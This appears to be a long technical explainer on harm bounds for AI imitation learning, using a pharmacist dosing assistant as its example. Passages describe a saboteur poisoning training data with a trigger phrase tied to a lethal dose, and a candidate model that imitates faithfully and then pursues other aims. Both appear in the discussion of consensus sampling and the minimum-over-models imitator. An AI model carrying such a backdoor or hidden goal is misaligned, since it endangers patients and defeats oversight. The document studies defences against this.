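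The task is easier when the demonstrator is a program that outputs its probabilities, as in the experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, where a teacher model scores text that the learner generated. With a human demonstrator, Cohen and colleagues bound KL(im‖dem) by having the imitator hand uncertain decisions back to the human. Even then, their bound on the probability of a bad event shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of 1/p.

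### Limits that do not chain

If the service trains its imitator further and limits how far the final system may move from the imitator, the final system is two steps away from the pharmacists. Even if the KL divergence at each step is small, the divergence between the final system and the pharmacists may not be, because KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

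Cohen and colleagues prove this with a counterexample about a single yes-or-no choice. Let the pharmacists recommend a withdrawn medicine with probability 0, and let both the imitator and the final system recommend it with probability ε/2, for any ε up to 1. Then:

- KL(final‖imitator) = 0, because the two are identical.
- KL(pharmacists‖imitator) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε.
- KL(final‖pharmacists) is infinite, because the final system does something the pharmacists never do.

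With ε = 0.01, the first two figures are 0 and 0.005 nats, and the final system still recommends the withdrawn medicine to one patient in 200. The final system is identical to the imitator, so the problem comes from the other step, where training controlled only KL(dem‖im).

Measuring both steps in the more useful direction, that of KL(im‖dem), helps, but the divergences still do not add. Suppose the imitator is within 0.01 nats of the pharmacists and the final system is within 0.01 nats of the imitator. The first step allows the harm rate to rise from one in a million to 0.16%, and the second allows it to rise to about 1%. A system with that harm rate is about 0.08 nats from the pharmacists, four times the sum of the two limits. The harm bound is still valid if the service calculates it one step at a time, as here, but it would be too low if the service added the limits to get 0.02 nats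 and applied the formula once.

Maximum ratios multiply across steps, so a factor of 2 followed by a factor of 3 gives at most a factor of 6. For Rényi divergence of finite order, *Renyi Differential Privacy* gives a weaker rule, in which a limit at one order for the whole requires limits at higher orders for each step. For example, limits at order 4 for the final system's step and order 3 for the imitator's step give a limit at order 2 for the whole. Total variation follows the simpler triangle inequality, so two errors of 0.01 add up to at most 0.02, but 0.02 is 20,000 times the pharmacists' harm rate.

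### What an optimizer does with a total variation limit

Everything so far concerns the worst imitator that a limit permits. An ordinary copying error might do far less harm, but a system that optimizes a score is more likely to find the worst case. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that maximizes a score while keeping its total variation distance from a base policy below some limit. They prove that it makes an action more probable than the base policy does only if that action is optimal for the score.

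The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system maximizes the score but raises the probability of a suboptimal action above its value under the base policy. Moving a small part of that excess to an optimal action would raise the score. It would not increase total variation, because the probability removed was part of the excess over the base policy. The system therefore was not maximizing the score.

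Suppose a scoring program gives its highest rating to a reply that tells parents a double dose works faster. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, the assistant moves 1% of its probability from low-rated replies to this one, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the pharmacists. That shift counts the same under total variation however rarely pharmacists would say such a thing. A limit of 0.01 nats on KL(im‖dem) would cap the reply's probability at about 0.16% if pharmacists gave it once in a million consultations, and would exclude it completely if they never gave it. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL for this reason. The theorem is a problem only when the highest-scoring reply is harmful, but that is when a service would want the limit to work.

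### Bounded ratios to a safe model

Vyas and colleagues found a way to limit the maximum ratio in work on copyright. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within k bits of the distribution of a safe model trained without that work. If closeness is measured by the maximum ratio, any event is at most 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe model. A safe model trained without a particular novel is extremely unlikely to reproduce a chapter of it, so a moderate k is enough to keep that unlikely for the k-near access-free model too.

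To build such a model, they split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁ and q₂. Rescaling these minimums to sum to 1 means dividing by 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), so for any event the combined model satisfies

probability ≤ (probability under the safe model) / (1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

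In one of their examples, q₁ and q₂ differ by a total variation of 0.01, and all of that difference comes from verbatim copying. Each model copies 1% of the time, but the combined model copies at most about 1.01 times as often as a model that was not trained on the text. So a total variation of 0.01 can be harmless if the system uses only what the two models have in common.

The inequality holds for any event, including harm, but the safe model does not automatically carry over. In copyright, the split guarantees a safe model for each work. The health service could get something similar by splitting its record by pharmacist, so that one careless or malicious pharmacist affects only one half. But a misprint in a reference book that every pharmacist uses would affect both halves, and the combined model would repeat it.

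The combined model can also give a harmful action too much probability when the halves disagree. Suppose a saboteur has planted examples in one half that pair a special phrase with a lethal dose. After that phrase, q₁ gives the lethal dose 99.9% of the time, while q₂ gives it once in a million. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is one in a million for the lethal dose and about one in a thousand for everything else combined. Rescaling these to sum to one raises the lethal dose to about 0.1%.

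The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids this by abstaining. It takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it draws a candidate reply from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the reply with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. For any type of harm, the algorithm's probability of causing it is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With two models, s = 1 and R = 10, the chance of the lethal dose after the saboteur's phrase is at most one in 100,000, and the algorithm abstains about 99% of the time.

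The method was also tested on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts at each setting from R = 1 to R = 4, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to zero as R rose. This supports the mechanism, but 30 prompts can only rule out failure rates above roughly 10%, so the evidence that the method controls a one-in-a-million harm comes from the proof.

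The guarantee is useful only when the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, since two models can give the same advice in different words. They expect more overlap where answers are tightly specified. The guarantee would therefore be more useful for a dosing assistant that returns a number of milligrams than for one that writes a paragraph.

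A bounded ratio also gives little protection if the safe model would do the harm when asked. Vyas and colleagues note that a model with no access to a text will still print it if the user pastes it into the prompt. The same problem arises when a patient types in a lethal dose and asks the assistant to repeat it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying, and adds that the definition gives no guarantee over many prompts, or for a single prompt built from a work's ideas. A patient could likewise piece together dangerous advice from several replies that each meet the bound. To cover that case, the service has to apply the ratio to the whole consultation, multiplying in one factor for each reply.

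## What recorded demonstrations can guarantee

Behaviour cloning takes a fixed record of consultations and a set of candidate policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, and picks the policy with the lowest log loss on that record. The pharmacists take no part after the record is complete, so the assistant never learns what they would do in a conversation its own mistakes have created. The service already knows how much harm a given distance from the pharmacists allows, but it still needs to know how small a distance n recorded consultations can guarantee.

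### How one deviation spoils later steps

The oldest analysis compares the imitator with the demonstrator one reply at a time. Let e be the probability that the imitator's next reply differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the T replies in a consultation and over the histories that the demonstrator produces. If the demonstrator chooses at random, even a perfect copy would often give a different reply by chance, so e is instead the average total variation distance between their next-reply distributions. This distance is the smallest possible probability that their replies differ when both use the same random numbers.

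Imagine a pharmacist and the assistant answering the same patient side by side. Until their replies first differ, they share a history that the pharmacist could have produced, so the measured error applies. If e_t is the error at reply t, the chance that they first differ there is at most e_t. Adding up over the consultation gives:

P(any deviation) ≤ e_1 + … + e_T = Te

After the first deviation, the assistant may be in a conversation unlike any in the record, and nothing limits its later errors. Suppose each reply can cost between 0 and 1. A first deviation at reply t can spoil that reply and all those after it, so:

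extra cost ≤ Σ e_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T²e

The total extra loss reaches T²e if all the error falls on the first reply, and about half that if it is spread evenly. For example, an assistant that reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms may get every later dose wrong. With 20 replies and an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of any deviation is at most 2%, but the extra loss can be as high as 0.4. If each error spoiled only its own reply, the extra loss would be at most 0.02.

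This growth is known as compounding error. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, credit its study to Ross and Bagnell and to Syed and Schapire, who also published in 2010. The second factor of T comes from costs that keep accumulating. A harm event either happens in a consultation or doesn't, so its bound has only one:

h ≤ p + Te

This bound is still weak for the pharmacists. To keep h below two in a million over 20 replies, the service would need an e of at most one in twenty million.

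### Scoring whole episodes

The step-by-step argument starts from a given e and covers the worst case for everything else. Foster and colleagues instead study what minimizing log loss on n complete episodes achieves. An episode's log loss is the sum of the losses at its steps, and the environment's factors again cancel, so minimizing it means choosing the policy under which the recorded episodes as a whole were most probable.

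Suppose the demonstrator's policy is one of the |Π| candidates (the realizability assumption), and let π be another candidate at squared Hellinger distance H² from it. For one episode drawn from the demonstrator, the average of √(P_π/P_dem) is 1 − H². For n independent episodes, the average of the product of these square roots is (1 − H²)^n, which is at most e^(−nH²).

Log loss can choose π only if π made the record at least as probable as the demonstrator's own policy did, which means that the product is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages e^(−nH²) can be 1 or more with a probability of at most e^(−nH²). The chance that log loss chooses any candidate farther away than d is therefore at most |Π|e^(−nd). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives:

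H² ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in an episode. A longer episode gives the imitator more chances to err, but it also provides more steps on which a bad candidate can be detected by its log loss. In terms of the older analysis, n episodes of T steps reduce the error per step, e, to roughly 1/(nT), so Te is roughly 1/n.

But the number of episodes needed can still depend on T through the number of candidates, |Π|. If the assistant uses the same parameters at every step, |Π| need not grow with the length of the consultation. If it learns a separate rule for each step and each of S possible situations, ln|Π| is proportional to T × S, and so is the number of episodes needed. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) give a bound of this form in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* and attribute it to Rajaraman and others.

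### What a million consultations buy

Suppose ln(|Π|/δ) is 100 and the service has one million recorded consultations. The squared Hellinger distance is then at most 0.0001, except with probability δ. Merging consultations into harm and no harm gives:

h ≤ (√p + √(2 × 0.0001))² ≈ 0.00023

The assistant might therefore give a dangerous answer in 2.3 consultations out of 10,000, about 230 times the pharmacists' rate.

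To guarantee at most k times the pharmacists' rate, the service needs about

n = 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / (p(√k − 1)²)

consultations. For ten times the rate, that is 43 million. For twice the rate, it is 1.2 billion, which at a thousand consultations a day would take about 3,200 years to collect. Confirming that the pharmacists' own rate is as low as one in a million took three million clean consultations, so learning to match it within a factor of two takes about 400 times as many as checking it.

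The value of 100 is also generous. With δ at 1%, it allows about as many candidate policies as 138 yes-or-no settings can describe. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has an ln|Π| of about 11 billion. Squared Hellinger distance is never above 1, so the bound gives no information until the service has more than 11 billion consultations. Finer counting methods treat nearly identical policies as one and can give much smaller numbers, but the service would have to calculate such a count for its own network before it could state any guarantee.

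A better proof could improve the constants but not remove the dependence on 1/p. Suppose a rare condition affects 11 patients in a million, and either of two medicines could be the right one. Pharmacists give the right medicine to ten of these patients and the wrong one to the eleventh, who is injured. A record of 10,000 consultations has a 90% chance of containing no such patient. From such a record, a learner with no other medical knowledge can only guess which medicine is right. If it picks one at random each time, it causes 5.5 injuries per million patients, compared with one for the pharmacists. No other rule does better both when the first medicine is right and when the second is.

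The general theory gives the same result. Li and colleagues collect the known bounds on how many demonstrations an imitator needs for its average score to come within ε of its demonstrator's, with each episode scored from 0 to 1. For a deterministic demonstrator, the number grows as 1/ε. For one that acts at random, it grows as σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's score, and a lower bound has the same form. If a harmful consultation scores 0 and any other scores 1, the variance is about p, the demonstrator's small probability of harm. Allowing an error no larger than p means setting ε = p, so the number of demonstrations grows as p/p², or 1/p.

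Demonstrations alone therefore give a much tighter guarantee, relative to the demonstrators' own rate of harm, for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose pharmacists recommend an unsuitable but fairly harmless cough syrup in 1% of consultations. The same million records would guarantee that the assistant does so in at most 1.3%, only 1.3 times the pharmacists' rate.

A real assistant may do much better than its bound guarantees. It might have learned from medical textbooks that a dose is lethal, or its network might generalize well from ordinary cases to rare ones. The bound accounts for neither possibility, so a service that relies on either needs separate evidence. All these counts also assume that the patients and their responses stay as they were in the record. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) note in *Learning When to Stop* that even infinite data cannot prevent arbitrarily bad performance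 when deployment leads to situations absent from training.

### Demonstrators who slip

The service might want more than a copy of its pharmacists. Some recorded answers contain typing errors or lapses of attention, and it would prefer an assistant that behaves as the pharmacists do when they make none. Sriraman and colleagues study this case by supposing that each recorded action comes from a clean policy with probability 1 − η and from some source of noise with probability η:

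recorded policy = (1 − η) × clean policy + η × noise

They prove that once η exceeds about 1/T, the number of recorded episodes needed to match the clean policy grows exponentially with T, even if the learner knows η and how the noise behaves. This is because a slip can take an episode somewhere the clean policy would never go. In the worst case, the learner can learn nothing about the clean route from what happens afterwards, so only episodes without a slip are informative to the end.

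If each reply in a 20-reply consultation has a 1% chance of containing a slip, 82% of consultations will have no slips, which leaves plenty of clean examples. But an assistant that writes word by word takes many more steps. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 0.7% of 500-word answers are clean, and only about two in a billion 2,000-word answers are.

In one experiment, models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher corrupted at a rate of 0.2. Models that learned from fixed records did far worse than models that received the teacher's responses to their own attempts, although both did about equally well with an uncorrupted teacher. Having the teacher respond to the learner's attempts reduces the exponential growth to polynomial growth.

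The bound still holds if it is measured against the pharmacists as they are, because their rate of one in a million already includes their slips, and a copy of the noisy policy inherits that rate. It may not hold if someone measures p on carefully reviewed answers, trains on unreviewed ones, and treats the two as the same demonstrator. Deleting bad consultations helps if reviewers can recognize them, but even a harmless slip matters here if it changes the course of the conversation.

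### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Every bound for behaviour cloning so far has assumed that some candidate policy exactly matches the pharmacists' own. This is unlikely for any real network, and in some cases it is plainly false. Suppose pharmacists can see a patient's kidney results on a screen, but the transcripts omit them. One patient in a thousand has kidney failure. The pharmacists give these patients a low dose and everyone else the standard one, so they never harm anyone.

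An assistant trained on the transcripts correctly learns that one patient in a thousand gets the low dose. The transcripts do not show which one, so the assistant gives low doses at random, and 99.9% of patients with kidney failure get the standard dose. The harm rate is therefore about one in a thousand, compared with zero for the pharmacists. The assistant's log loss is the lowest possible for any model with access only to the transcripts, so collecting more of them will not reduce it.

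Statisticians call this misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that log loss can also make a bad situation worse, because it may not choose the best of the available candidates. Let m be the squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator to the closest candidate. They seek guarantees of the form

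H² ≤ C·m + (a term that shrinks as n grows)

Ideally C would be a small constant. For log loss, they prove that C can be as large as about T ln W, where W is the largest ratio, at any step, of the demonstrator's probability for an action to a candidate's. (With plain log loss, C also grows as 1/δ, but training on several parts of the record and comparing the results removes that factor.)

Suppose the best candidate is very good, with m equal to one in a million. On its own, it could do harm at no more than about six times the pharmacists' rate. With 20 replies and W = 1,000, T ln W is 138. Ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify, selecting by log loss could yield a candidate that does harm at 310 times the pharmacists' rate, even with unlimited data.

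If W is infinite, there may be no guarantee. An excellent candidate might give zero probability to one odd but harmless remark that a pharmacist made once. Its log loss on the record would then be infinite, so behaviour cloning would reject it in favour of any candidate that allows the remark, however poor that candidate is otherwise.

The damage comes from the logarithm, which has no upper limit. Rohatgi and colleagues describe another method, the ρ-estimator, that compares each candidate with every rival and scores the probability ratio x for each whole episode as

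τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

This score always lies between −1 and 1, so a single strange consultation cannot determine the result. The method reduces C to a constant that does not depend on T. It is impractical for large networks because it must search for the best candidate and its strongest rival at the same time.

A fix that needs less computation seems unlikely. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have a C proportional to T, even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrator. Their proof uses an example where m is only 2^(−T), which they acknowledge as a limitation, so it does not show that such methods must do this badly when m is large. They also give cryptographic evidence that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better in general, even for a fairly simple family of models.

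For a rare harm, the existence of m matters more than the size of C. More data shrinks only the second term. The service could guarantee no more than twice the pharmacists' rate only if some candidate were within about 0.00000009 of them, and it cannot measure that distance from the record. It can at least put everything the pharmacists saw into the transcripts, including the kidney results.

### Doses on a continuous scale

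Text consists of separate symbols, so an assistant can match a pharmacist's reply exactly, but an assistant that controls an infusion pump cannot be expected to match a flow rate to the last decimal place. If a pharmacist always sets 2 ml an hour and the assistant always sets 2.001, both the total variation and the squared Hellinger distance are 1, their maximum. The bounds above then allow any amount of harm, even though the difference is trivial.

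Measuring how far apart the settings are may not be enough for a guarantee, because small differences can have large effects. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that this can happen even when the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. In some such cases, every smooth and deterministic imitator has an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

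A made-up pump shows how this can happen. Let x be the difference between the drug level in a patient's blood and the target. The body removes 10% of the difference each hour, so a pharmacist can leave the pump alone:

x_next = 0.9x

The assistant has wrongly learned to add 0.3x to the level each hour, which gives

x_next = 1.2x

In the record, x is never more than about 0.001, so the mistake changes the level by only 0.0003 and barely affects the training loss. In use, x grows by 20% an hour, going from 0.001 to about 9 units in 50 hours. The pharmacist kept the level so steady that the record contains almost no evidence of how to respond when it drifts.

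The theorem may not apply if the imitator reacts abruptly, uses more than the current state, or varies its randomness strongly from state to state, or if the demonstrator's own behaviour covers a wide enough range. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on two of these exceptions. In action chunking, the imitator chooses a block of actions at once and carries them out without checking the state again. This interrupts the feedback between its errors and its responses, and if the system settles by itself, the disturbance dies away in the meantime.

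Chunking is not enough if the system needs constant correction to stay stable. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues' second result applies to every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during some recordings, so that the data include how the demonstrator recovers. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. It would be much harder to justify on a patient, because it means deliberately setting the pump slightly wrong.

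Even where these remedies work, they bound only the average squared distance from the demonstrator's path. The chance of straying by more than a given margin is at most that average divided by the margin squared. For a rare harm, this bound is again added to p.

### A filter added after training

If the recorded demonstrations cannot rule out a lethal dose, the service could block it. A safety filter (or safety layer) checks each action the imitator proposes and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one. For example, it might replace any dose above the legal maximum with advice to see a doctor. If the filter recognizes every such dose, none can reach the user, whatever the assistant has learned.

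The filter also changes which conversations the assistant has. Geiger and Straehle study how this affects imitation when engineers add the filter only at test time. They assume that the demonstrator always acts safely and that the filter alters only actions the demonstrator never takes. Their imitator also trained by acting in the environment, and its time-averaged distribution over states and actions is within ε of the demonstrator's in total variation.

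If the filter was present during training, the imitator's total cost differs from the demonstrator's by at most 2εT times the largest cost per step. If the filter was added only at test time, the difference can grow in proportion to εT² until every step goes wrong.

In their example, a car follows another at a steady distance. At each step, the imitator drifts too close with a small probability δ. Without the filter, it enters an unsafe state but has learned to recover within a few steps. With the filter, the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The imitator never visited the side strip in training, so it has not learned how to leave and stays there for the rest of the drive.

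Suppose δ is one in 100,000 and the drive lasts 1,000 steps. If each drift causes two bad steps before recovery, the expected number of bad steps is about 0.02. If the filter prevents a crash but leaves the imitator on the side strip, unable to recover, each drift causes bad steps for the rest of the drive, about 500 on average, and the expected number rises to about 5.

Under the same two assumptions, the harm limits for behaviour cloning still hold when the filter is added. The filter never alters an action that the demonstrator might take, so it cannot lower the imitator's probability of any episode the demonstrator can produce. Total variation and squared Hellinger distance depend only on how much probability the two distributions share on those episodes, so the filter cannot increase either distance. The service's limit of 2.3 in 10,000 therefore still applies to harms the filter misses,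 such as a patient who is told to see a doctor and waits too long. The maximum probability ratio can increase, however, because the filter may move a lot of probability to a reply that pharmacists rarely give.

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and Geiger and Straehle found only slight evidence of it in practice. They trained imitators on drone recordings of about 1,500 cars on a highway. Without a filter, the imitators crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs. Adding the filter prevented this in every run, whether or not the imitators had trained with it. Training with the filter brought them only slightly closer to the human drivers' paths, if at all. Geiger and Straehle measured this over four seconds of driving, which leaves little time for a car to get stuck.

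The assumption about the demonstrator could easily fail at a pharmacy. Some palliative care patients need morphine doses far above the usual maximum, and a pharmacist who knows their history will approve these doses. A filter that blocks them changes answers the pharmacists give, so it can increase the imitator's distance from the pharmacists and may leave a patient in severe pain without adequate relief.

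## Learning while the demonstrator can still be asked

The service could keep some pharmacists on call while the assistant works, to learn what they would do in conversations that the assistant's own mistakes create. Their time is expensive, but it can make a better kind of guarantee possible. With the right rule for when to ask them, the assistant's harm rate stays within a small factor of the pharmacists' own, except with a probability that the service can make very small. But the rule has demanding conditions, and nobody can yet run it exactly on a system the size of a language model.

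### Correcting the imitator where it goes wrong

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method for training an imitator in the situations its own behaviour creates. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) describe it as a loop in *EnsembleDAgger*. An initial imitator learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then shares control with the demonstrator, who supplies the action they would have chosen at every step, even when the imitator is in control. These new examples join the training data, the imitator trains again, and the process repeats. In one common version, the demonstrator's share of control shrinks by a constant factor each round. If an assistant imitating a pharmacist reads pounds as kilograms, the pharmacist corrects it in the conversations that result from the mistake, so one error need not spoil every later reply.

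The correction may come too late for the patient in that conversation. Menda and colleagues point out that this version sometimes lets the imitator act even when it proposes something highly unsafe. DAgger's theory also assumes that the environment restarts. According to Cohen and colleagues, it requires repeated access to identical copies of the environment, which they compare to a driving agent getting a new car whenever it crashes. A text line restarts in the sense that each consultation brings a new patient, but this doesn't undo an injury to an earlier one.

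### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for environments that never restart. It has no separate training phase. It starts with only a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, and it queries the demonstrator often at first and less as it learns.

Each candidate π starts with a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. After some history, the weight becomes

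w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × product of π(action | earlier history) over the steps the demonstrator chose

The product leaves out the imitator's own actions, which are no evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

The imitator then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. Suppose four models of the pharmacists have weights 0.9, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and α is 0.001. The first three stay in this top set, but the fourth drops out for now because it has only 0.0001 of the total.

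For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Here are the three surviving models when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give:

| Model | Ask for the weight | Answer from age | Send to a doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

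The assistant chooses each reply itself with the probability in the bottom row. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it asks a pharmacist to pick the reply, then updates the weights based on the pharmacist's choice.

Taking the minimum matters most for actions the demonstrator would never choose. Suppose model C also gave a 1% chance to a withdrawn medicine, which models A and B rule out. An imitator that averaged the models by weight would recommend it about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times the pharmacists' total harm rate. An imitator that takes the minimum, which is zero here, would never recommend it unprompted. The minimum also protects against a candidate model that predicts the pharmacists well for years and then pursues other aims. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator cannot choose an action to which that policy gives zero probability, even if the deviating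 model favours it.

### What the theorems promise

All the theorems assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, |A| the number of possible actions and θ_t the probability of a query at step t. One large number appears in most of the bounds:

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Theorem 1 limits the asking:

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …] ≤ s

The bound involves cubes because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ. In ordinary prediction, where every step supplies data, the total squared disagreement among the top models is finite, and seeing only some of the choices adds one more factor of θ. The theorem does not rule out the imitator asking forever. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to less than 3, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop completely.

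Theorem 2 gives the chance that the true policy stays in the top set throughout:

P(true policy always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true policy's current weight, W. When the demonstrator chooses an action, Bayes' rule multiplies W by dem(a)/mix(a), where mix(a) is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. The expected new reciprocal is therefore

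sum over a of dem(a) × mix(a) / (W × dem(a)) ≤ 1/W

So the reciprocal starts at 1/w and never rises on average. A non-negative quantity of this kind reaches 1/α with probability at most (1/w)/(1/α), or α/w. The policy cannot drop out while its weight stays above α.

The other two theorems also require fairness, from both the environment and the demonstrator. Theorem 4 assumes α < w and bounds the more useful direction of KL divergence over t steps, given that the true policy stays in the top set:

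KL(im‖dem) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The bound per step shrinks towards zero as t grows, though the total keeps rising.

Theorem 5 concerns a harm event that the demonstrator causes within t steps with probability p. Let h be the probability that the imitator causes it while the true policy stays in the top set. The published formula is long, but the proof behind it reduces to

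h × exp(−(t²s/h)^(1/3)) ≤ p

The left side grows with h, so a given p sets an upper bound on h. The bound goes to zero as p does, but whether it is useful depends on how large s is.

### The bounds on a small example

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on a fictional travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator answers four yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a yes to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or 531,441, candidate policies. The 17 possible actions are the sixteen combinations of answers and doing nothing. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

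With α at 10^−14, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. A client needs a restaurant on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide. The low rate of asking is encouraging, but the evidence on rare harm is weak, because 20 runs without losing a client can only rule out a loss rate above about 14% per run.

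The theorems give far weaker numbers. If all the candidates start with equal weight, w is 1/531,441, and

s = 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42 ≈ 2.2 × 10^50

Theorem 1 therefore limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to 2.2 × 10^50, but a sum of 32,768 such terms cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. Theorem 4 limits the KL divergence to about 6 × 10^19 nats, but the total is already below about 23,000 because no step can raise an action's probability by more than a factor of two. Only Theorem 2 gives a useful bound here, limiting the probability that the true policy leaves the top set to about five in a billion.

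For Theorem 5, setting h = 1 shows when the ceiling drops below certainty. This requires

p < exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)) ≈ exp(−6.2 × 10^19)

Such a probability would begin with about 27 quintillion zeros if written as a decimal. But even the least likely history that can occur at this travel agency has a probability of about exp(−235,000) under the demonstrator. Theorem 5 therefore gives no guarantee about any event that can happen there.

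A better choice of candidates or α would not make the ceiling useful for the pharmacists. Since w and α cannot exceed 1, s is at least 72 whenever there are two or more actions. For a harm with p = one in a million, the ceiling is below 1 only if t²s is less than (ln 1,000,000)³, about 2,637. With s = 72, t²s exceeds that limit from the seventh step on, so a consultation with 20 replies is too long, even if the service knew the pharmacists' policy in advance.

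A rough estimate predicts the actual number of queries much better. Suppose a client wants a Michelin star with probability 1/3, and a rival candidate policy assigns this a probability of 2/3. Each answer from the demonstrator doubles or halves the rival's weight relative to the true policy's, and in the long run this ratio shrinks by about a fifth per answer. The ratio therefore takes about 140 answers to fall below 10^−14. Three clients would need about 420 answers, fairly close to the 487 that the imitator requested.

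### A bound for one consultation

The proof of Theorem 5 starts from a simple fact that is worth more to the health service than the theorem. While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set cannot be higher than the demonstrator's own. The imitator therefore chooses action a by itself with a probability of at most dem(a). It asks with probability θ, and the demonstrator then chooses a with probability dem(a). Altogether,

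im(a) ≤ dem(a) + θ × dem(a) = (1 + θ) × dem(a)

In the paracetamol example, suppose model A is the true one. The assistant sends the parent to a doctor by itself with probability 0.05 and through a pharmacist with probability 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075. The total is 0.0575, exactly 1.15 times the pharmacists' rate of 0.05.

Under fairness, the factors multiply over a consultation, and their product bounds the maximum probability ratio. This is the only measure whose bound stays proportional to p. The bound in Theorem 5 is not proportional to p because it has to cover harm events that happen only during unusually long periods of asking, when the product of the factors could be enormous.

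The service can prevent this with a small change to the algorithm. Whenever the leftover probability exceeds 1%, the assistant asks for certain. The pharmacist then chooses the reply, so its probability is exactly the pharmacists' own, and the factor for that step is 1. Every other step has a factor of at most 1.01. Over 20 replies, the product is at most 1.01^20, or about 1.22, which gives

h ≤ 1.22p + α/w

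where h now includes the chance that the true policy leaves the top set. This bound is a derivation from the inequality above and does not appear in the paper. Theorem 2 still applies, because its proof works for any rule that decides from the history when to ask. If α/w is one in ten million, the assistant's harm rate is at most about 1.3 times the pharmacists' rate of one in a million.

Learning from recorded demonstrations required about 1.2 billion consultations to guarantee twice that rate, even with a generous count of candidates. The new bound does not depend on the number of consultations. An assistant that has seen little data has many plausible models left, so it asks the pharmacists more often, which takes more of their time but does not raise the harm rate.

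### Stopping instead of asking

There may be no pharmacist to ask at three in the morning. The assistant could then end the conversation with a probability equal to what is left over, perhaps with a fixed message that it cannot help.

The harm bound for this version is also a derivation. While the true policy is in the top set, the assistant gives each reply with a probability of at most dem(a), and no pharmacist adds anything. Multiply these factors along any conversation up to the moment harm occurs, and the environment's factors cancel as before. The assistant therefore reaches each such moment with at most the pharmacists' probability, and adding up over all of them gives at most p. The true policy is missing from the top set with a probability of at most α/w, so

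h ≤ p + α/w

The assistant can learn from recorded consultations alone, since Theorem 2 needs only choices that the demonstrator made. The inequality holds after every history, however rare, so it still holds if the patients change, as long as p is the pharmacists' rate with the new patients. Behaviour cloning had no such protection. But the chance of failure applies once to the whole record, rather than separately to each consultation. If a misleading record removes the true policy before launch, every later consultation may suffer.

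A stopping assistant may never have seen one of the 11 patients in a million for whom either of two medicines could be right. Its top set then includes some models that favour one medicine and some that favour the other. If each medicine gets zero probability from at least one of these models, the minimum for both is zero and the assistant declines to answer. This avoids injuring the patient with a wrong guess but gives no help. An assistant that never answers anyone also meets the bound, so the service must check how often this one stops. Stops are easy to measure because they are visible and probably far more common than harm.

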